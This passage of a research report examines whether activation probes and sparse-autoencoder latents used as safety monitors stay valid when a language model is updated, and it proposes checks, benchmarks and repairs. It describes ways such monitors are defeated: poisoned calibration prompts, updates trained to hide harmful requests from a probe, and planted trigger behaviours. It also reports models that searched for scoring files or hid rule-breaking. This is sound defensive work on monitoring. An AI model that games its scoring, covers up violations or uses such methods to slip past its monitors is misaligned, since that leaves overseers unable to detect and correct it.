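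By the end of training, chains of these links connected 64% of the active latents in Pythia-160M to the roughly fifty persistent ones. But 99.6% of the links between the persistent latents reflected overlapping contexts rather than strict inclusion, so this structure is much looser than an ontology's hierarchy. It could help to choose between two candidates, as the parent "eyelid" helps to interpret "tarsus". Absorption would mislead such a method. If the latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short", the latent for "short" never fires with it, even though its meaning is narrower. A lab could also use this as a warning sign. If the old version's general latent fired almost every time a specific latent did, but their matches in the new version never fire together, absorption is a likely explanation.

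**Logic** has no real counterpart for latents, because nobody writes statements about them that a match could contradict. Causal tests can partly replace it, since they too can reject a match without a list of known correct matches. If removing the old latent makes refusals less likely and removing its supposed match doesn't, the match is wrong for any purpose that depends on this effect. Li's removal test rejected many pairs that met the usual similarity cutoff.

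A causal test gives weaker grounds for rejection than a contradiction. Its result is a matter of degree and depends on the texts used. It can also be irrelevant to an alarm, which only has to fire at the right time. Testing latents one at a time can also miss effects that several latents share. In the experiments by Stecher and colleagues, the usual single-latent test gave similar results for broad and narrow latents, but removing whole groups across layers revealed a large difference between them.

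Another check from ontology matching, conservativity, needs no logical statements about latents. If a mapping links both "session chair" and "speaker" to "presenter", it implies that session chairs and speakers are the same. Likewise, if an old latent for explosives and one for fireworks both match a single new latent, an alarm on the new latent won't show which of the two set it off. A lab can find such cases by listing every new latent that is the best match for more than one old latent.

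**One-to-one matching** works well for ontologies because each usually has a single entry for a concept, but it discards correct matches when a latent splits. Feature research is ahead in handling one-to-many matches, because the transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues can match one latent to several, while ontology programs have had little success with such matches.

### Building a test with known changes

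Without experts who can list the features of a real model, researchers can create versions with known differences, as Qiang and colleagues did. The table lists six proposed kinds. Most use existing techniques, but nobody seems to have combined them into a benchmark for tracking features.

| Test version | How to make it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbered dictionary | Shuffle the latents of an SAE | Every latent remains |
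| Rotated model | Rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights | Every feature remains, in a new direction |
| Retrained dictionary | Train a second SAE on the same model with a new seed | Every feature of the model remains, though latents may differ |
| Edited dictionary | Split, merge, weaken or delete chosen latents | Known for each edited latent |
| Planted behaviour | Fine-tune the model to react to a trigger | One behaviour is new |
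| Artificial activations | Add up known features, then change some of them | Known for every feature |

The renumbered and rotated versions show what a method relies on, because each is easy for some methods and impossible for others. A method that matches latents by number fails on the renumbered version, and one that compares directions without fitting a map fails on the rotated version. The retrained dictionary tests for false alarms, since the model is the same and any change a method reports in it is an error.

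Editing a dictionary is the closest equivalent of the *OM4OV* tests. Suppose an explosives latent fires on 1,000 tokens. Researchers could split it by assigning 800 of these tokens to one new latent and 200 to another, both with the original direction and firing strengths. To imitate absorption, they could instead set the explosives latent to zero wherever a latent for one particular compound is active and add its contribution to that latent. If the strengths of the two latents keep a constant ratio on those tokens, as Suvorikova and colleagues assume in their model of absorption, the sum has one fixed direction and the reconstruction stays the same. A real encoder couldn't produce all of these patterns, so the benchmark would have to store the firing strengths directly.

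Planting a behaviour is more realistic, but researchers know less precisely what a correct result looks like. They know that the model has learned to react to a trigger, as Anthropic's sleeper agents did, but not which latents should have changed. Fine-tuning may also alter unrelated features. Treating the fine-tuned model as the earlier version turns the addition into a deletion, which provides a second test without further training. To create an update, researchers could train two copies of the model to show the same behaviour in response to different triggers and treat one copy as the successor of the other.

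The scoring matters as much as the versions. Ontology researchers have already run into several of the problems:

- **Updates need a separate score.** Otherwise, unchanged latents can hide the failures, as they did for Agent-OM.
- **Hard cases need one too.** On the anatomy test, these are the concepts whose names differ. For features, they could be the matches that a simple baseline misses, such as taking the latent with the most similar direction. If the baseline finds 900 of 1,000 matches and a new method finds those and 30 more, its recall is 93%, but only 30% on the hard cases.
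- **"No match" has to be a possible answer.** A test that always includes the right partner among the candidates is much easier than the full task, as BERTMap's results on tumour concepts showed.
- **The answer key shouldn't come from the method under test.** If researchers define the correct matches by firing similarity, methods that use firing similarity will win.
- **Some versions should stay private.** Otherwise, developers can tune their programs on the answers, as they can with the anatomy key.

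Researchers also have to estimate how much the results depend on the sample of texts. Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents, not single tokens, because tokens within a document aren't independent. They require researchers to choose the latents of interest in advance or on separate data, because picking the best-matching latents and reporting their matches on the same texts would make the results look too good.

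### When 75% recurrence doesn't mean 30 of 40

Suppose a lab monitors 40 latents and knows that 75% of the latents in its dictionary reappear when it trains a new SAE. If the monitored latents are typical, the lab should expect to find 30 again and lose 10. The actual number lost would vary by chance, usually between 5 and 15.

But a 75% average can combine groups of latents with very different reappearance rates. In the T-Tech experiments, which found this average for GPT-2, most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none. If 76% of a dictionary's latents each have a 98% chance of reappearing and the other 24% each have a 2% chance, the average is still about 75%. The table shows how many of the 40 the lab should expect to lose, depending on how many belong to the unstable group.

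| Monitored latents in the unstable group | Expected losses out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 39.2 |

Several findings suggest that safety latents do worse than average. They often concern rare requests, and in the T-Tech experiments the unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Suvorikova and colleagues found that in larger dictionaries, latents with little total activity accounted for a substantial part of the disagreement between seeds. Stecher and colleagues found that latents with narrow firing patterns rarely survived to the end of training, although retraining noise may explain part of this.

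The way a lab chooses its latents can add to the problem. A lab that picks the latents with the largest individual effects may select the ones that Delisle and Tan found least repeatable. A lab that tries thousands of latents and keeps the 40 that best detect harmful requests in one test set will have selected some of them by luck. Updates may also change these latents more than others, because labs often fine-tune the behaviour that a safety monitor is meant to detect. This may be one reason the probes for personal data did so badly in Duan's tests.

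However, a lab can choose latents that have already reappeared across several seeds, and its 40 latents could then reappear much more often than average. Even if a latent is lost, the model may still have the feature.

Past versions could help predict which latents are at risk of not persisting. *Release Early, Release Often* describes earlier work that used previous releases of biomedical ontologies to predict which classes would gain new content. Stecher and colleagues similarly used six properties of a latent's firing after 1,000 training steps to predict whether it would be one of the persistent latents at the end, with an AUROC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. The most useful properties were how widely a latent fired and how its firing overlapped with that of other latents. A lab with several past versions could fit such a predictor to its own dictionaries. The predictor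 would need to cover many rare latents, which Stecher and colleagues excluded with an activity cutoff.

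## What checks could a lab run before it relies on a monitor in a new version?

Google and Anthropic have described probes that run in their products. They explain in detail how they built and tested the probes for one model, but say little about what happens to them when the next model arrives. The evidence for a checking procedure therefore comes mostly from research on open models.

### What developers have published

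In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. They chose each threshold on a separate set of prompts by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. When their probe decided the clear cases and Gemini judged the uncertain 8%, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

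*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, meaning that its decisions were recorded but not acted on. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Claude Fable 5, a later model, also has a two-stage safeguard against cyber misuse that starts by screening activations, according to SC Media's report on the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks).

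Anthropic also uses SAE latents to study its models before release. It tried them among several tools when assessing Claude Opus 4.6, then used them on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview, training an SAE on one snapshot from post-training and picking out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring). It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files that would show how its task was scored.

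Anthropic's description of this pipeline does not include a test of whether the features kept their meaning between snapshots. Anthropic did find that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A percentile threshold that is recomputed for every snapshot could hide a change of meaning, because each feature would still flag 1% of the calibration transcripts no matter what it now responds to.

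Labs have also published little about how they revalidate deployed probes. Neither probe paper's main text describes a routine for this or reports how an old probe performed on a successor model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for its experiments and one on Sonnet 4.5 in production, so Anthropic presumably trained a new one, but the paper doesn't compare the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and updated cyber safeguards that cause fewer false positives. Anthropic doesn't say in the card's summary whether it retrained any probes for this. It isn't clear that any company leaves an old probe in place after an update. Shire and Kim call this an assumption of their study.

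### What to save before the update

The easiest step has to come first, while the old version is still running. The lab saves a set of harmless prompts and a set of labelled harmful ones, along with each prompt's score on the old version. It also records the threshold *T*, the layer, the tokens that the probe reads and the chat format, because a change in any of these can be mistaken for a change in the model.

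Saving the old version's activations is also worthwhile, because the lab can use them with the original text to fit a map between the two versions even after it has retired the old one. Activations for 1,000 prompts, at 4,096 two-byte numbers per prompt, take up about 8 megabytes.

Labels in a saved test set can become wrong if the lab changes its rules. For example, Fable 5's safeguards were designed to block users from looking for vulnerabilities in source code, but Fable 5.1 lets all users do this. A test set built for Fable 5 might label such a request as harmful, so the new monitor would be marked as missing it when it had correctly allowed it.

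The lab also has to control who can edit the stored prompts. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 harmless prompts with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest, then reset the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, about ten stored prompts can reach *T*. The ten planted prompts accounted for all of these, so *T* rose above the score of every harmless prompt, and the monitor then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

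### False alarms at the live threshold

After the update, the lab runs the harmless prompts through the new version and counts how many reach *T*. Duan found that quantization rarely hurt a probe's ranking of prompts, and recommends revalidating monitors by default after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate after every update. Shire and Kim's advice is safer because a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable false-positive rate. Running a thousand prompts also takes very little compute.

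However, a thousand prompts give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 1%, a fresh sample of 1,000 will contain 10 false alarms on average, but the count will usually fall anywhere from about 4 to 17. If an update doubles the rate to 2%, the average rises to 20, but about 30% of samples will still contain 17 or fewer. With 10,000 prompts, the usual range at a 1% rate is about 81 to 120, so a doubled rate, which would produce about 200, is easy to detect. Monitors that flag a smaller share of traffic need far more prompts. A system that flags 0.05%, like Anthropic's, needs 200,000 prompts to produce about 100 alarms.

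Reusing the prompts the lab used to set the old threshold reduces this noise, because an unchanged model would give them the same scores. But the lab chose *T* to fit those prompts, so results on them overstate how well the old threshold works. A lab can use them for a first check, then confirm the result with fresh prompts.

Shire and Kim also tested a check that uses all the scores instead of only the few near *T*. It takes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the stored harmless prompts' scores before the update (0) and after it (1), and treats both sets of scores as bell curves:

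estimated change = tail((*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁) / tail((*T* − *μ*₀)/*σ*₀)

Here tail(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve above *x*. The check gives a warning if the estimated change is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier bell-curve example, where an update raised the rate from 1% to 6.4%, the estimated change is 6.4, so the check would give a warning. The check needs no labels beyond knowing that the stored prompts are harmless.

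They compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. In about 103 of these, the false-positive rate on separate prompts had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged monitors flagged | Undamaged monitors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated change in the rate | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count on the stored prompts | 94% | 89% |
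| Test for any difference between old and new scores | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage. The last test caught the most but raised a false warning for almost half of the undamaged monitors, because scores can change a lot without moving many prompts across *T*. The estimate had only a small advantage over the direct count. The estimate can fail when the scores don't follow a bell curve or the change is close to the cutoff. For Qwen2.5-7B's update from base to assistant, it flagged only about one in three damaged combinations. Since the estimate and the direct count use the same scores, a lab can run both and test more prompts if they disagree.

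The consequences of a higher false-positive rate depend on what the alarm does. In a two-stage system, extra alarms from the probe mostly use more computing power. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the worst update in Shire and Kim's tests raised the rate 5.2-fold. If the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe passes on rose by the same factor, it would go from 5.5% to about 28%, and the more compute-intensive classifier would run about five times as often.

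A lab may also change the target rate on purpose. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, so they are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. The right comparison is therefore with the new version's target rate.

### Detection, one category at a time

The lab next runs the labelled harmful prompts to find out what the monitor misses, which harmless prompts can't show. It counts how many reach *T* separately for each kind of harm and each kind of input, because an overall figure can hide a failure on one kind. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, so a lab that tested only short prompts would have approved it.

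A lab could also check detection separately for each category of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls an update and trains the model to hide one of three kinds of harmful prompt from the probe. For one kind, the attack succeeded in three of five runs, meaning that detection fell by at least 10 percentage points, even after a threshold reset, while the AUROC rule and the estimated rate gave no warning. Shire and Kim then looked for a fall in detection in any category, using 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts set aside for each. In the stronger version of the attack, this check flagged all eight cases in which detection had fallen by at least 10 points, including the three successful attacks. However, they designed the check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it. Its estimates of how much detection had fallen were also rough.

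A lab could start from its own rules when choosing categories. For example, Anthropic has published a list of the harms that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are and aren't meant to block.

Testing a monitor on only a few prompts in a category leaves its miss rate there uncertain. A monitor that misses 6% of harmful requests would still catch all 50 harmful prompts in a test about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 50 prompts doesn't rule out a 6% miss rate. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with similar confidence, the lab would need about 300 prompts without a miss.

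These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Google's test set of 17,108 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) came from applying known techniques to a much smaller set of attacks, so it contains far fewer than 17,108 distinct requests.

Small test sets are more informative if the lab has kept the old monitor's score on each prompt. Suppose the old monitor caught 40 of 50 prompts and the new one catches 33. From the totals alone, the drop from 80% to 66% could easily be due to chance. But a prompt-by-prompt comparison might show that the new monitor misses eight prompts the old one caught and catches only one the old one missed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If the lab tests 20 categories, though, at least one such result is likely by chance, so the lab should confirm it on new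 prompts before acting.

### Repair and retest

If only the false-positive rate has changed, resetting the threshold is the fix that takes the least work. If the monitor still catches too few harmful prompts at the new threshold, the lab can try fixes that take more work. In Duan's order, the lab first maps the new activations onto the old ones without labels, then recalibrates the scores, then trains on a few labels, and finally retrains on a full labelled set. Mapping the activations worsened some false-positive rates that had been fine, so the lab has to measure both error rates again after every fix.

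A check of a repaired monitor also needs prompts that weren't used in the repair. If the lab sets a threshold to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts, the monitor will flag 1% of those prompts whether or not the repair worked. The lab could split its stored prompts in half before starting, using one half for the repair and the other for the check, though each half will give a noisier result than the full set.

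A shadow deployment is a useful last test, because real traffic contains kinds of text that nobody thought to store. Staff can read a sample of the flagged exchanges to see what triggers the monitor. To count misses, they would also have to read exchanges that the monitor passed, and harmful ones are so rare that a random sample may contain none.

### Extra checks for latents

The lab needs to measure the same error rates for an alarm built on a latent. If it has too few harmful examples to measure them reliably, it also needs evidence that the alarm is still reading the same feature.

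A lab that has trained an SAE on the new version first looks for latents that fire on the same texts as the old latent, including texts chosen because they activate the old latent. It then compares the best match's similarity to the old latent with the latent's noise level. To measure the noise level, the lab trains several SAEs on the old version with new seeds and records how similar the best match in each is to the old latent.

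Suppose the lab retrains five SAEs on the old version, and their best matches have firing similarities between 0.88 and 0.95. A similarity of 0.91 in the new version would then be no sign of change. A similarity of 0.80 would be lower than all five, but this is only weak evidence of change. If the update changed nothing, the new version's SAE is equivalent to a sixth retraining run, so it has a one in six chance of having the lowest similarity. To reduce that chance to 5%, the lab would need 19 retrained SAEs. Few labs will train that many for every update, but they need to do it only once for each old version, and they can use the same SAEs for all its monitored latents.

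The most demanding check is to remove the latent from the old version and its match from the new one, then compare how the outputs change. This is worth doing because in Li's tests on vision models, many pairs that looked alike had different effects. A lab should look at what the model does after the change, as well as how often it misbehaves. In one test, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview with a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for login credentials. Both amplifying and suppressing the feature reduced the searching, so a lab that measured only the rate of searching would have recorded the same effect for both. But amplifying the feature often made the model refuse the task, while suppressing it led the model to do the task by ordinary means.

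If the lab uses the latent only as an alarm, a change in the latent's effect is a reason to read more of the texts that set off the alarm.

### Recording the result

The lab can then put each monitored latent into one of four groups, adapted from those used for ontology versions.

| Result | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Remain | One latent fires on the same texts, and both error rates are on target | Keep the alarm |
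| Update | One latent fires on the same texts, but its strength or effect has changed | Reset the threshold and retest |
| Split | Several latents together fire on the old one's texts | Add up their strengths, set a new threshold and retest |
| Lost | No latent or small group matches as well as in the retrained SAEs | Train a probe on the model's activations |

The record should include the number of prompts and retrained SAEs behind each decision, so that readers can later tell a "remain" decision based on 50 prompts from one based on 5,000.

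Keeping past results for both probes and latents would also help a lab decide what to test first. In Duan's experiments, the same probes tended to fail after different kinds of fine-tuning. Of the combinations of model, property and layer that had a large drop in AUROC after either LoRA or QLoRA, about three quarters had one after both. Monitors that failed after the last fine-tune should therefore be among the first tested after the next one.

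### Why not retrain every probe?

A lab could skip the repairs and the matching by training new probes for every version. The case for this is strong for monitors that detect harmful requests, because training a probe takes little compute and labels are easy to produce. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times, on about 3,200 examples, and picked the best run. For their earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had written from a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used an existing classifier to label the data for its probes, and those labels worked about as well as labels from the process that generated the data.

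A retrained probe still needs its own threshold and a measurement of both error rates. Retraining also makes earlier attack tests less useful. Hired testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past Anthropic's production system, but a retrained probe may have weaknesses they had no chance to find. So may an old probe on a new model, so either case is a reason to repeat some of the attacks.

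The main drawback of retraining a probe is that its results are harder to compare over time. Suppose the old monitor flagged 40 of 100,000 transcripts, and after an update the retrained one flags 80 of 100,000 new ones. The model may be misbehaving more often, or the probe may be more sensitive. To tell which, the lab can run the old transcripts through the new version and score them with the new probe. If the new probe flags about 75 of them, most of the increase comes from the monitor. If it flags about 40, and mostly the same ones as before, the behaviour has probably changed. This check compares firing patterns, so a lab that retrains every probe still needs that part of the matching procedure to follow a trend.

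Retraining a probe is least practical when it has to detect rare behaviour by the model itself. Anthropic found a few cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what they had done, but it has not seen this in the final version. A lab that wanted to train a probe for such cover-ups would have no natural examples from the version it needs to monitor.

A lab could run the early transcripts through the final version, but the model would then be reading about a cover-up instead of carrying one out. Features can fire in both situations, and Anthropic had to filter out transcripts in which a feature fired only because the model was reading about the concept. Artificial examples are also an unreliable substitute. Anthropic used pairs of purpose-written prompts to build a probe for whether the model believes it is being tested. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated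 only weakly with those of a second method, in which a language model describes activations in words.

For behaviour this rare, a lab has reason to keep the old monitor even after training a replacement. If it runs both on the new version, each transcript where they disagree is worth reading, and some may become the labelled examples the lab lacks.
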